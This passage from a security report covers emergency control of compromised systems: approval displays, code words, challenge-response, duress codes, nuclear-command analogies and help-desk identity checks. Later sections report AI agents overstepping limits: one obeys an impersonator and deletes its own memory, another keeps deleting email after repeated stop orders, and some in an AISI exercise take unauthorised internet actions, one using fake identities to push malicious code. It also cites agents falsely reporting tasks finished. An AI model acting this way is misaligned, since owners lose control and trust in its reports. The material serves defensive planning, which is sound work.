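Every arrangement so far controls who can act, but approvers also need to know what they are approving. Suppose an intruder alters the approval page so that an engineer and a director each see a request to restart the payroll server, when the actual command creates a new administrator account. Both approve it in good faith, and the log records two valid approvals.

A threshold scheme has the same weakness, because five holders can correctly combine their shares to sign a message that none of them has read carefully. The employees who approved Storm-2949's security prompts probably made a similar mistake.

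Adding approvers helps only if each has a separate chance of noticing that a request is false. If each has an 80% chance of noticing, two working independently will both miss it 4% of the time. If they all read the same altered page, and the alteration is perfect, they will all miss it, no matter how many there are.

IANA does this check itself rather than leaving it to the card holders. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares the list of keys for signature a month or two before each ceremony and sends it to IANA over a secure connection. The policy requires IANA to verify the list, either by tracing it to the previous set of keys or by confirming it through a separate channel with people it recognises at Verisign. At the ceremony, staff follow a published script while witnesses check each step.

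The policy also limits the damage if a false list gets through. Staff may use the key only to sign the root zone's own set of keys, or to prove that IANA has the key. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days. A company could limit its emergency key in the same way, so that the key can stop agents and restore named administrators but cannot, for example, export customer data.

Each approver should also have a separate device that receives the actual command and displays its own plain-language translation, instead of a description supplied by the system requesting approval. The approvers can then compare a fingerprint of the command by reading it to each other over an out-of-band channel. The fingerprint is a short code that almost certainly changes if the command changes. Devices of different makes are better, because if both run the same software, one flaw may cause both to display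 the command incorrectly.

Displaying a command accurately is of little use if it is too long to understand, and few people can check 2,000 lines of code during an emergency. The owners can write and review a handful of emergency commands in advance and keep printed copies of their cryptographic fingerprints in the safe. The approvers then only need to check that the fingerprint on the screen matches the printed one. Approving an unplanned command will take longer, as it probably should.

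### Shares stolen while the holders combine them

Shares that have been kept safe for years can all be stolen when their holders use them on a compromised machine. In Shamir's example, company executives insert magnetic cards into a machine that rebuilds the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. Shamir wrote that the machine need not be protected against inspection, since it contains no secret. That is true while the machine is idle, but if an intruder has altered it, it can keep a copy of the key the next time the executives use it, and they will see only a correctly signed cheque.

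The holders should combine their shares on an offline machine that has never been connected to the compromised network. They should set it up from a clean source, use it for nothing else, and erase it afterwards. If they are signing an order, they should copy only the signed order, not the key, to a new storage device. They still have to trust the machine's hardware, and a request can be false even if the machine is offline, so they also need separate displays.

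A more ambitious remedy is never to rebuild the key. Each holder uses a share to calculate part of the result, and another machine combines the parts. In the cryptographers' election, each committee member had to compute a contribution to the decryption and upload only that. A thief who controlled the combining machine would learn the election result but not the members' private keys. However, the software is more complicated than Shamir's scheme, and a company that has never rehearsed using it may do better to rebuild the key on an offline laptop in a locked room.

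## Code words, challenge and response, and duress signals

Approvers who read a fingerprint to each other over the telephone have to know who is on the other end. Software can now clone a voice, so a familiar voice proves little. Approvers can instead agree on a code word beforehand, but code words have three different uses, and a word that works well for one can fail for another.

### Three jobs for a word

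A code word can help identify a person, as when a director says "marigold" on a call to confirm her identity. It can authorise an act, as when "copper" means that the engineer on duty may replace the signing key. It can also command a machine, as when an operator types "halt" and a program ends an agent's run.

| Job | Who should know the word | What the word should be tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a person | That person and whoever checks | One person |
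| Authorising an act | Those entitled to order the act and whoever carries it out | One act, preferably on one occasion |
| Commanding a machine | Anyone who may need it | A program that the agent cannot alter |

If the company uses "marigold" both to identify the director and to authorise actions, the engineer who hears it knows that she is calling but has no proof of what she ordered. An intruder who learns the word can attach it to any order. "Copper" would be a poor way to identify callers, because everybody on the duty roster may know it.

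A word for stopping a machine often shouldn't be secret, since the first person to see an agent deleting files may be a trainee. Perez points out that if anyone can press an escalator's stop button, somebody may press it for no reason and the sudden halt may injure riders. Stopping most agents needlessly does little enough harm that owners can accept this risk. But knowing a public word is no evidence that someone is authorised, so restarting the agent should require a different, secret word.

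### How hard a word is to guess

Anyone with a numbered list of 7,776 words can pick one at random by rolling five dice, which can fall in 7,776 ways. A random word is harder to guess than one a person makes up, because people tend to choose the name of a pet or a football club.

If the person checking the word allows five guesses and then hangs up, an intruder who has the 7,776-word list but not the word succeeds with probability 5 ÷ 7,776, or 0.064%. That is low enough for a single telephone call. But if 100 employees each have their own word and the intruder makes five guesses at each, the chance that at least one guess succeeds is about 6%. The company therefore has to count failed attempts across all its staff.

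Limiting attempts doesn't help once an intruder can test guesses on his own machine. A computer system usually stores a scrambled version of a phrase, called a hash, instead of the phrase itself. An intruder who steals the hash can scramble one guess after another until he finds a match, and nobody can cut him off. The figures in the table are based on a billion guesses a second.

| Words in the phrase | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
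|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,776 | 8 millionths of a second |
| 2 | 60 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 | 470 billion | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 42 days |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 900 years |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7 million years |

On average, the intruder succeeds after trying half the possible combinations. With a thousand such machines, guessing four words takes about an hour, five words less than a year, and six words 7,000 years. The owners can also choose a hash that is deliberately slow to compute. If each guess takes 10,000 times as much work, a single machine needs more than 1,100 years to guess four words.

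A longer list also helps, but less than adding another word. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) calculates that five words from a standard Unix dictionary of just over 25,000 words give up to 73 bits of security, or about 2⁷³ possible phrases. That is about 340 times as many as five words from the shorter list, whereas adding a sixth word to the shorter list multiplies the number by 7,776. The larger dictionary also contains many words that people would mishear or misspell over a bad line.

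One random word is therefore enough when a person listens and limits the guesses. A phrase that a machine stores should have six.

### Replay

Making a code word hard to guess doesn't protect it from an intruder who overhears it. If a compromised phone or chat system carries a six-word phrase, the intruder can repeat it later to someone else, which is called a replay. OpenAI's agents took credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging platform, so they could have read any code word that staff had typed there.

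Encryption protects a code word as it travels between two devices, but not on a device that the intruder controls. Meeting software that records and transcribes calls adds to the risk, because an agent with access to the transcripts could look up last month's word. The safe rule is not to reuse a code word once anyone has spoken or typed it over equipment that might be compromised.

The cheapest remedy is a one-time list. The owners print two copies of a numbered list of, say, 50 random words, one for the engineer and one for the director. When the director calls, the engineer asks for word 17, and both cross it out. An intruder who has recorded the first 17 words cannot work out the eighteenth from them, because the owners chose each word separately.

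The engineer must cross out word 17 as soon as he asks for it, even if the line goes dead before he hears the answer. Otherwise an intruder who cut the call could phone back and use the word himself. If several people shared one list, each would need to know which words the others had used. It is simpler to give every pair its own list, but ten people would then need 45 lists. A single photograph of a list exposes all its unused words.

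Sealed codes guard against someone photographing a code before it is needed. The owners put each code in an opaque, tamper-evident envelope, write on the outside which act the code authorises, and lock the envelope in a safe. Whoever may order the act keeps a matching code elsewhere. When an order arrives, the engineer opens the envelope for that act and compares the two codes. Nobody can trick or bribe the engineer into revealing the code earlier, because he has not seen it. Staff should inspect the envelopes at every drill and replace any that someone has opened. They should also make the codes with dice or on an offline machine, since a network printer may keep a copy of what it prints.

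In challenge and response, the secret is never sent over the line. The director and the engineer each have a small device with no network connection, and both devices hold the same long random secret. A call goes as follows.

1. The director says what she wants, for example to stop all agents, which has the number 04 on a printed list of acts.
2. The engineer's device produces a random challenge, such as 482913, and he reads it to her.
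3. She enters the challenge and the number 04 into her device, which combines them with the secret to compute a six-digit response.
4. She reads out the response.
5. The engineer's device does the same calculation, and he checks that the two responses match.

An intruder who overhears a challenge and its response can't reuse that response on the next call, which will have a new challenge. The calculation also has to be hard to reverse. If the devices merely added the challenge to the secret, the intruder could subtract the challenge from the response to get the secret. Real devices use a function called a message authentication code, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from its output to the secret.

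A listener who records calls can still test guesses at the secret. If the secret is a four-word phrase instead of a long random number, there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. One recorded call rules out all but about one in a million, which leaves 3.7 billion. A second call leaves about 3,700, and a third almost certainly leaves only the right one. At a billion guesses a second, the whole search takes about 42 days. A machine should therefore generate the secret, and no one should have to remember it.

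Including the number 04 in the calculation ties the response to one act. If an intruder relaying the call tells the engineer that the director wants a new administrator account, which is act 11, the director's response will not match. The calculation should also include the name of the person responding. Without it, an impostor could put the engineer's own challenge back to him as if it were new, then repeat his answer to him.

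Because the engineer and the director hold the same secret, an intruder who steals the engineer's copy can pose as the director. The passkeys on emergency accounts avoid this because checking a passkey's signature requires only public information. But a long signature is hard to read aloud over the telephone, so a shared-secret device or a paper list, which needs no battery, is more practical for an emergency call.

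### How nuclear forces use codes

Nuclear forces use codes for all three jobs and mostly keep those jobs separate. According to Brookings (2020), a US president ordering a nuclear strike would prove his or her identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit", which the president carries at all times. The Secretary of Defense or another official would then generally verify that the order came from the president, a check that does not cover whether the order is wise.

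Codes have also been used to authorise action. In late 1958 the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, in an exercise that the National Security Archive describes. Crews received frequent routine radio messages that needed no answer, and they stayed in their orbits unless they received a differently marked message, the "go-code", which would have committed them to combat. The Air Force called this system positive control, and its most important feature was that a broken radio would not lead to an attack.

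Other codes command machines. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch today's Minuteman III missiles. Many nuclear weapons also contain a permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Karn (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, quotes a message that mentions "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", a memorandum of 6 June 1962 signed by President Kennedy.

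Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the US government introduced permissive action links to keep control of nuclear weapons that were physically in allies' hands, or so close to the West German border that an invading army might capture them, rather than to restrain rogue American generals. A lock on the weapon itself suits that problem because whoever takes the weapon may have plenty of time to work on it.

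The earliest links were three-digit combination locks. Some later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the combination. Electronic versions took six digits and later twelve, and too many wrong codes would disable the weapon until it went back to the factory. The number of permitted tries doesn't seem to be public. If it were five, a thief would have one chance in 2,000 of guessing a four-digit code and five chances in a trillion of guessing a twelve-digit one. With the same five tries, a single word from the 7,776-word list would be slightly easier to guess than the four-digit code.

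Designers realised that a thief could bypass the lock by wiring around the early links, so they buried later links deep inside the weapon and made some weapons disable themselves if anyone tampered with them.

### Were the launch codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, claimed that the code to unlock Minuteman missiles was 00000000 until 1977. In 2014 the military told Congress it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

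Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. A manual in force in 1973 shows the launch centre's code panel set to eight zeros and gives this as the normal setting. The launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch beside the code but none for entering a different code. Blair writes that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place during the launch procedure.

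The manuals prove that the panel normally showed zeros. The evidence that the zeros remained during a launch is the missing step and Blair's memory, which together make a strong case. The Air Force may not have regarded the panel's resting position as a code, which would make its denial consistent with the manuals, but the public record does not settle this.

The location of the code mattered more than its digits. Blair quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews could not launch on their own. After the change, the code came with the launch order. Before it, the crew had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, so eight random digits on the same panel would have restrained them no better than eight zeros. The Air Force made the change partly because it wanted to let one of the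 two crew members sleep during a shift, leaving no one to watch the other constantly.

Many news reports wrongly treat the zeros as the code for a permissive action link. Bellovin writes that a permissive action link is part of the bomb, while the disputed panel controlled the missile that carried it, and that Blair's original note contained the same mistake. He was still not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon worried a lot about locks that might prevent an authorised launch.

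### What carries over to computing

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets the standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise. Any emergency route can fail in two corresponding ways, by shutting out the owner or by letting in the wrong party. The zeros look like an attempt to avoid the first error by accepting more risk of the second.

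The 1977 change applies directly to computing systems. A code that unlocks an emergency command should arrive with the order, from somebody outside the room, and not be stored in a file on the machine it unlocks. The lesson about wiring also applies. If a web page requires a code word but the server behind it will carry out the command without one, an intruder will send the command straight to the server.

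Limiting the number of tries needs more care for an emergency account than for a weapon. A weapon that disables itself is safe, and its owners have others. But if an emergency account disables itself after five wrong codes, an intruder can lock the owners out by deliberately entering wrong ones. Allowing one guess an hour is better. An intruder would then need up to 324 days to find a single word and about 6,900 years to find two, while the owners would never wait longer than an hour.

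Another difference is that an agent keeps running until somebody stops it, rather than waiting for a code as a bomb does. A company could imitate the bombers by giving an agent permission that expires every few hours unless a person renews it with a new code. If the telephone line were cut, the agent would then stop when its permission expired. This seems worthwhile for a long experiment, although staff who renew a permission six times a day will soon do it without checking, and a hospital's records system should not stop because someone missed a renewal.

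Few companies could copy the rest of the nuclear system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems, all supporting a narrow set of orders. A company's administrators may need to give hundreds of different orders, many of them unforeseen. Unlike a bomb, which exists in one place, a signing key can be copied by an intruder, and disabling the original does not disable the copy.

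The encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 forbids AI projects from undermining the authentication of nuclear commands and requires positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A company could easily adopt a similar rule that forbids AI agents to create, store or check its emergency codes.

### Codes for people under duress

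A correct response shows that the right person is answering, but she may be under threat from a robber beside her, or from an intruder on another line who says he will publish stolen records. A duress code appears to work normally but signals that its user is being coerced. Burglar alarms commonly have one, so that a homeowner forced to switch off the alarm can type a second number that silences it and calls for help.

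Clark and Hengartner assume that the attacker knows duress codes exist and how the scheme works, but does not know the victim's passwords. He can watch what she types, make her log in several times with different passwords, and make her write down all the passwords she knows so that he can choose among them at random. Whether a scheme withstands him depends largely on his goal.

A burglar wants to avoid setting off an alarm. If the victim has one normal and one panic password, forcing her to enter both guarantees an alarm, so his best plan is to pick one at random. This works half the time, and Clark and Hengartner think a 50% chance of arrest would deter most burglars. With nine panic passwords, he would succeed one time in ten.

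A robber at a cash machine, by contrast, may accept an alarm as long as he leaves with some usable money. If the panic password makes the machine issue marked notes, he can make the victim withdraw money twice, with a different password each time, so that one withdrawal is in unmarked notes. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever somebody enters two different passwords within a short period, and keeping it locked for longer than the robber can wait. The lock has to work the same way whichever password comes first, because if only the panic password triggered it, the robber would learn which one that was. He can still beat the scheme if he knows that the victim logged in normally a few minutes earlier, because any password that then locks the account must be the panic one.

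Locking fails against somebody who can wait, such as an employer who forces an employee to vote online in front of him. He can come back after the lock ends, or use the lock to prevent her from voting. She needs so many panic passwords that he can never exhaust them. The simplest way to provide them is to treat every wrong password as a panic signal, but then every typing error also raises an alarm. If 200 people log in twice a day and mistype 2% of the time, that makes eight false alarms a day.

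Clark and Hengartner propose a password of five dictionary words. Entering any other five dictionary words sends a panic signal, and entering anything else produces an ordinary error. The victim can invent as many panic passwords as needed. Clark and Hengartner also suggest that most typing errors produce non-words, which would not trigger the signal, but they offer this as an intuition, without data.

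The scheme suits voting because the server can quietly discard votes cast under duress. If the panic password opened a real session on an administrator's account, anyone could get in by typing any five dictionary words. The system would have to present a convincing fake session instead, a problem Clark and Hengartner leave unsolved. If the system has a limited number of fakes, a patient attacker who demands repeated logins can dismiss any that he sees twice.

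Their schemes also assume that the system receiving the password is not working with the attacker. An owner whose login service is compromised cannot assume this. An agent that reads the service's alerts will see the silent alarm, possibly before the security team does. A duress signal should therefore go to a person over an out-of-band channel, perhaps as an innocent phrase in a telephone call. The listener's reaction must seem normal to the coercer. If engineers always say "that will take ten minutes" before carrying out an emergency order, they can also say it after hearing a duress phrase and use the ten minutes to block the order.

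Some duress codes destroy what the attacker wants. Bandie's *pam_panic* describes a login program for Linux computers in which a second password erases the keys to an encrypted disk, making its contents unreadable. The attacker will soon notice and may punish the person who typed the password. During an incident at a company, the program might also destroy evidence, and an intruder who learned the second password could use it to make the company's data unreadable. An offline copy of the disk's keys would remove much of that risk.

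Recovery features can defeat all of these schemes. If the victim can reset a password by answering questions, the attacker will demand the answers instead of the password. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and resetting passwords in person, in a place where nobody can coerce the user.

### When the listener is an AI agent

People increasingly direct agents by typing to them in chat programs. Agreeing a code word with the agent itself is risky, because an agent can badly misjudge who is speaking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts, their own virtual computers and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat programs and other tools.

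One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. When a stranger asked Ash for private information, it refused and told the stranger to ask Chris. The stranger then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed because Discord gives each account a number that stays the same when the display name changes.

The stranger then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and accepted the stranger as its owner because of the name and a plausible tone. It complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the stranger change its name and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to report an invented emergency about a dangerous man, and Ash sent a warning to its whole mailing list.

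Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, but this works only on services that have such numbers. A secret word in the instructions would be no safer. Agents in the study disclosed sensitive information to strangers and could rewrite their own instructions, so a stranger might persuade one to reveal or replace the word. An ordinary program should check the account number before the message reaches the model. The study shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and the agent, Ash, ran on only one model, Kimi K2.5.

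An agent may disobey even its real owner. Summer Yue let OpenClaw sort her email in February 2026. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* identifies her as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She told the agent to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and her instruction was lost.

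Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent began deleting old mail in bulk. At 6:01 pm she typed "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and a minute after that "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

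OpenClaw had a working stop command. Its gateway, the program that passes messages between the chat service and the model, handles certain commands itself, and OpenClaw's *Slash commands* (2026) specifies that the user must send each one as a separate message. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the gateway had previously recognised only "/stop" and six plain words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The message had to match exactly. None of Yue's three messages did, so if she was running a version with the old list, the gateway would have treated them as conversation, and sending "stop" by itself might have saved her the run.

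The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, but its tests still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes that phrase and commands in several other languages, but no longer includes "wait". No list can cover every way a frightened person might phrase an order, so owners should choose one short word, print it beside the screen and practise typing it. GoClaw, another agent program, lets owners choose their own stop phrases, which default to "STOP", and accepts the phrase if a user types it several times in a row, according to its *Panic Stop* instructions.

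By default, OpenClaw passes any other message to the model at its next step, to guide the work in progress. The model then processes "please don't delete anything else" together with its task, its notes and the emails, and produces whatever its training makes likely. It may well stop, but compaction can remove the message, the model can misread it, and text from an intruder can contradict it. The message is therefore a request. For a word to act as a control, a program must compare it with a list and end the run without involving the model.

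The difference grows with the number of agents. If a model obeyed 99% of requests to stop, sending one to each of the roughly 1,200 agents that Perez counts in OpenAI's July incident would leave about twelve running. Owners can tell which kind of word they have by asking whether it would still work if the model did the opposite of everything it was told. OpenClaw's exact stop words pass this test, at least for the run itself. To end a background process that the agent has started, OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent, which fails the test.

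A drill should check the computer's list of running programs and not rely on the agent's reply. Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, and the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding and then answered the next message. The gateway that listens for the word may run on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with administrator rights, as some in the study had, could alter it. If that happens, the owners have to stop the agent from outside by cutting off its machine, network or credentials.

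## Checking who is asking when voices and messages can be forged

A code word or a hardware key helps only someone who still has it. Suppose a thief takes an administrator's bag, which holds her laptop, phone, hardware key and printed list of code words. The administrator borrows a phone, calls the help desk, reports the theft and asks for a new login. An impostor would tell the same story, since it explains why the caller can't pass any of the usual checks.

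When someone loses her credentials, the help desk has to readmit her on other evidence. If that evidence is easy to fake, the strength of the lost credentials no longer matters, because an intruder who can't copy a hardware key can ask for a new one. Impostors are harder to spot after a compromise, because the owners may revoke everybody's credentials at once, and an impostor's call is then one among hundreds of genuine ones.

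### An identity check in order

The help desk should assume that the intruder reads the company's email and chat. A message on either can alert staff to a problem but can't show who sent it. Staff also shouldn't use email or chat to discuss how they will check someone's identity, because an intruder who knows the questions can prepare answers. The phone numbers in the online staff directory are suspect too, because an intruder who can alter accounts, as Storm-2949 did, might put his own number there.

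The help desk should then hang up and call back on an out-of-band channel, such as an outside phone line, using a number that the company recorded before the incident and kept on paper. Staff shouldn't rely on the number displayed on an incoming call, because callers can falsify it. A call-back tests whether the caller has a particular phone, regardless of how convincing they sound. It fails if an intruder has the phone or has diverted its calls, and it can't reach an administrator whose phone was in the stolen bag. The company should therefore record a second number for each administrator, such as a home landline.

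Next, a colleague who knows the caller should speak to her. The help desk has to choose the colleague and look up the phone number itself, because an impostor could name an accomplice. The colleague should ask about something that both of them remember and nobody wrote down, such as what went wrong during the last office move. A date of birth or a manager's name proves little, since strangers can find out both.

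The caller should appear in person before the company restores the highest rights, such as creating administrators. A colleague compares her with a photograph on file and hands her a new key. An AI agent can't turn up at the office, and a human impostor who does risks arrest.

### NIST's rules for account recovery

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recognise four general ways to restore access for a user who has lost the means to log in. Each has a weakness when the company's systems are compromised.

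| Method | How it works | Likely weakness in a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The user keeps a random code of at least 64 bits offline and can use it once | The user may lose it along with everything else |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends at least six digits to an address on file | An intruder may read the message |
| Recovery contact | A trusted associate receives the code and passes it on | An impostor may persuade the associate |
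| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves her identity again, much as she did at enrolment | It can be slow, and documents can be forged |

A 64-bit code is about as hard to guess as five random words from the 7,776-word list. A six-digit code is much easier to guess, so it expires after 10 minutes if the service sends it by text or voice, or after 24 hours if by email.

For an account that normally requires two login factors, the user needs two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a login factor that she still has. If she proved her identity when she enrolled, she can do so again instead. The same rules cover most accounts at NIST's highest level, which requires hardware whose key cannot be extracted. But a user at that level who originally proved her identity in a supervised, face-to-face session must match the biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, taken then. A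 company that wants this protection for its administrators has to collect the samples before an emergency.

Every recovery also triggers a notification to the addresses on file, with instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. This gives the real owner a chance to object, unless the notification goes to a mailbox the intruder controls. According to NIST's *Change Log*, an earlier revision stopped accepting email as an out-of-band channel for login, yet the current rules still allow recovery codes to be sent by email. An organisation planning for a compromise should not allow this, at least for company mailboxes. The earlier revision also dropped security questions with answers registered in advance, because they amount to passwords, often very weak ones.

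### Help desks that let impostors in

Security questions failed to stop intruders at the Co-op, a British retail group, in April 2025. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, described the attack in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The intruders impersonated one of his colleagues, answered several security questions correctly and got the colleague's account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later.

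The Co-op's defences detected the intrusion within minutes, but the intruders still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The company rebuilt about 40 important pieces of equipment and restored service after around two weeks. The missing check may have been a call to the colleague on a number already on file. Even a text message about the reset might have given the colleague an hour to raise the alarm.

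Intruders had attacked Marks and Spencer, another British retailer, eight days earlier. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details, and a third party was also involved. The company took two days to notice and expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

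Norman's description is further evidence that personal details prove little about who is calling, but it doesn't establish which check was missing. He also said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems. A help desk in an organisation of that size can't know its callers, so the person who vouches for a caller has to come from the caller's own team.

Clorox, an American maker of household products, alleges a more basic failure in a lawsuit against Cognizant, which ran its help desk. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the complaint includes partial transcripts in which an intruder asks for password resets and the staff comply without checking who he is. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox's procedure required staff to send callers to a verification tool called MyID. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox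 Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) says they also had to notify the relevant people after any reset, and puts the damage at an estimated $380 million.

Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. If the transcripts are accurate and complete, the staff made no identity check. Improving the written procedure would not have helped much, since they did not follow the one they had. Software that blocks a password reset until someone has completed the verification would have made the check harder to skip.

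People often cite the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the American casino company, as another help-desk impersonation. In a petition to the Federal Trade Commission, MGM Resorts International (2024) confirmed that the attack forced it to operate temporarily without its IT systems. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *FTC, MGM close to solving dispute over costly 2023 cyberattack* (2025) gives an estimated cost of $100 million and nine days of disruption. These facts don't establish how the intruders got in, so the case can't safely be used to say which check was missing.

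### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Help-desk staff may be tempted to skip the call-back because they recognise the caller's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how reliably people recognise voices. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The listeners didn't know that some of the voices were artificial. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about recordings of 100 public figures, clones of their voices, and blends of two voices.

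The table gives the share of answers in which the two clips were judged to come from the same person. The different people in the last row had similar voices in one study. In the other, they were of the same sex and similar in age and accent.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
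| Real clips of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners in both studies accepted clones nearly as often as real voices. Tang and Groh's listeners also rejected 31% of the genuine pairs, so a help desk that identified callers by voice might turn away many rightful owners.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 callers are impostors using cloned voices. About 62 of the 90 genuine callers and about six of the ten impostors would sound right, based on Tang and Groh's averages. Recognising a caller's voice would therefore reduce the chance that the caller is an impostor only from 10% to nearly 9%. If the impostors used their own voices, it would reduce that chance to 4%.

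Listening for signs of a fake does not help much either. When Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or artificial, the listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Guessing would have given 50%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put average accuracy on fake audio at 62%, based on only eight results.

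Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that close friends and partners might be harder to fool. But in an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases. A colleague who vouches for a caller should therefore rely on what the caller remembers rather than on the caller's voice.

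Evidence is mixed on whether training helps people detect cloned voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a brief course changed listeners' brain activity but did not make them better at telling clones from real speech, while the paper on cognitive load cites a study in which training did help. Software is not an easy alternative, because automatic speaker-identification systems also perform much worse on cloned voices, according to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*.

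All these figures come from people listening to recordings. Accuracy on a live call to a real help desk could be higher, because the listener can ask questions, or lower, because the line may be poor and the caller may be pressing for a quick answer.

The FBI advises people to agree on a secret word in advance. The person checking can then ignore the voice, and an administrator who has lost her bag may still remember the word.

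### AI systems as persuaders and impostors

An impostor who fails a check may still talk somebody into skipping it, and AI systems are now very good at persuading people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight paid hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

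AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. Each person in the last experiment could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed and volume. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did as well as it did. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

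A help desk can take away this advantage by refusing to argue in a chat window. Staff note the name and the request, end the conversation and begin the call-back. If they have no power to waive the check, the caller gains nothing by persuading them.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about help desks. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies or charity by text, whereas a help-desk worker has a rule to follow and may be on the phone. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. This matters little for a help desk, because a worker can reset a password in a minute, before the effects fade.

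An AI agent has also tried to deceive a real person without anyone telling it to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise on several of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

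In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But the incident shows that one agent can pose as several people supporting a request online, so an approver should count only supporters whom the company itself has contacted.

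Unlike a help desk, the maintainer could also inspect the code. A request for a new password looks the same whoever makes it, so the help desk's decision depends entirely on the identity check.

### What a delay costs

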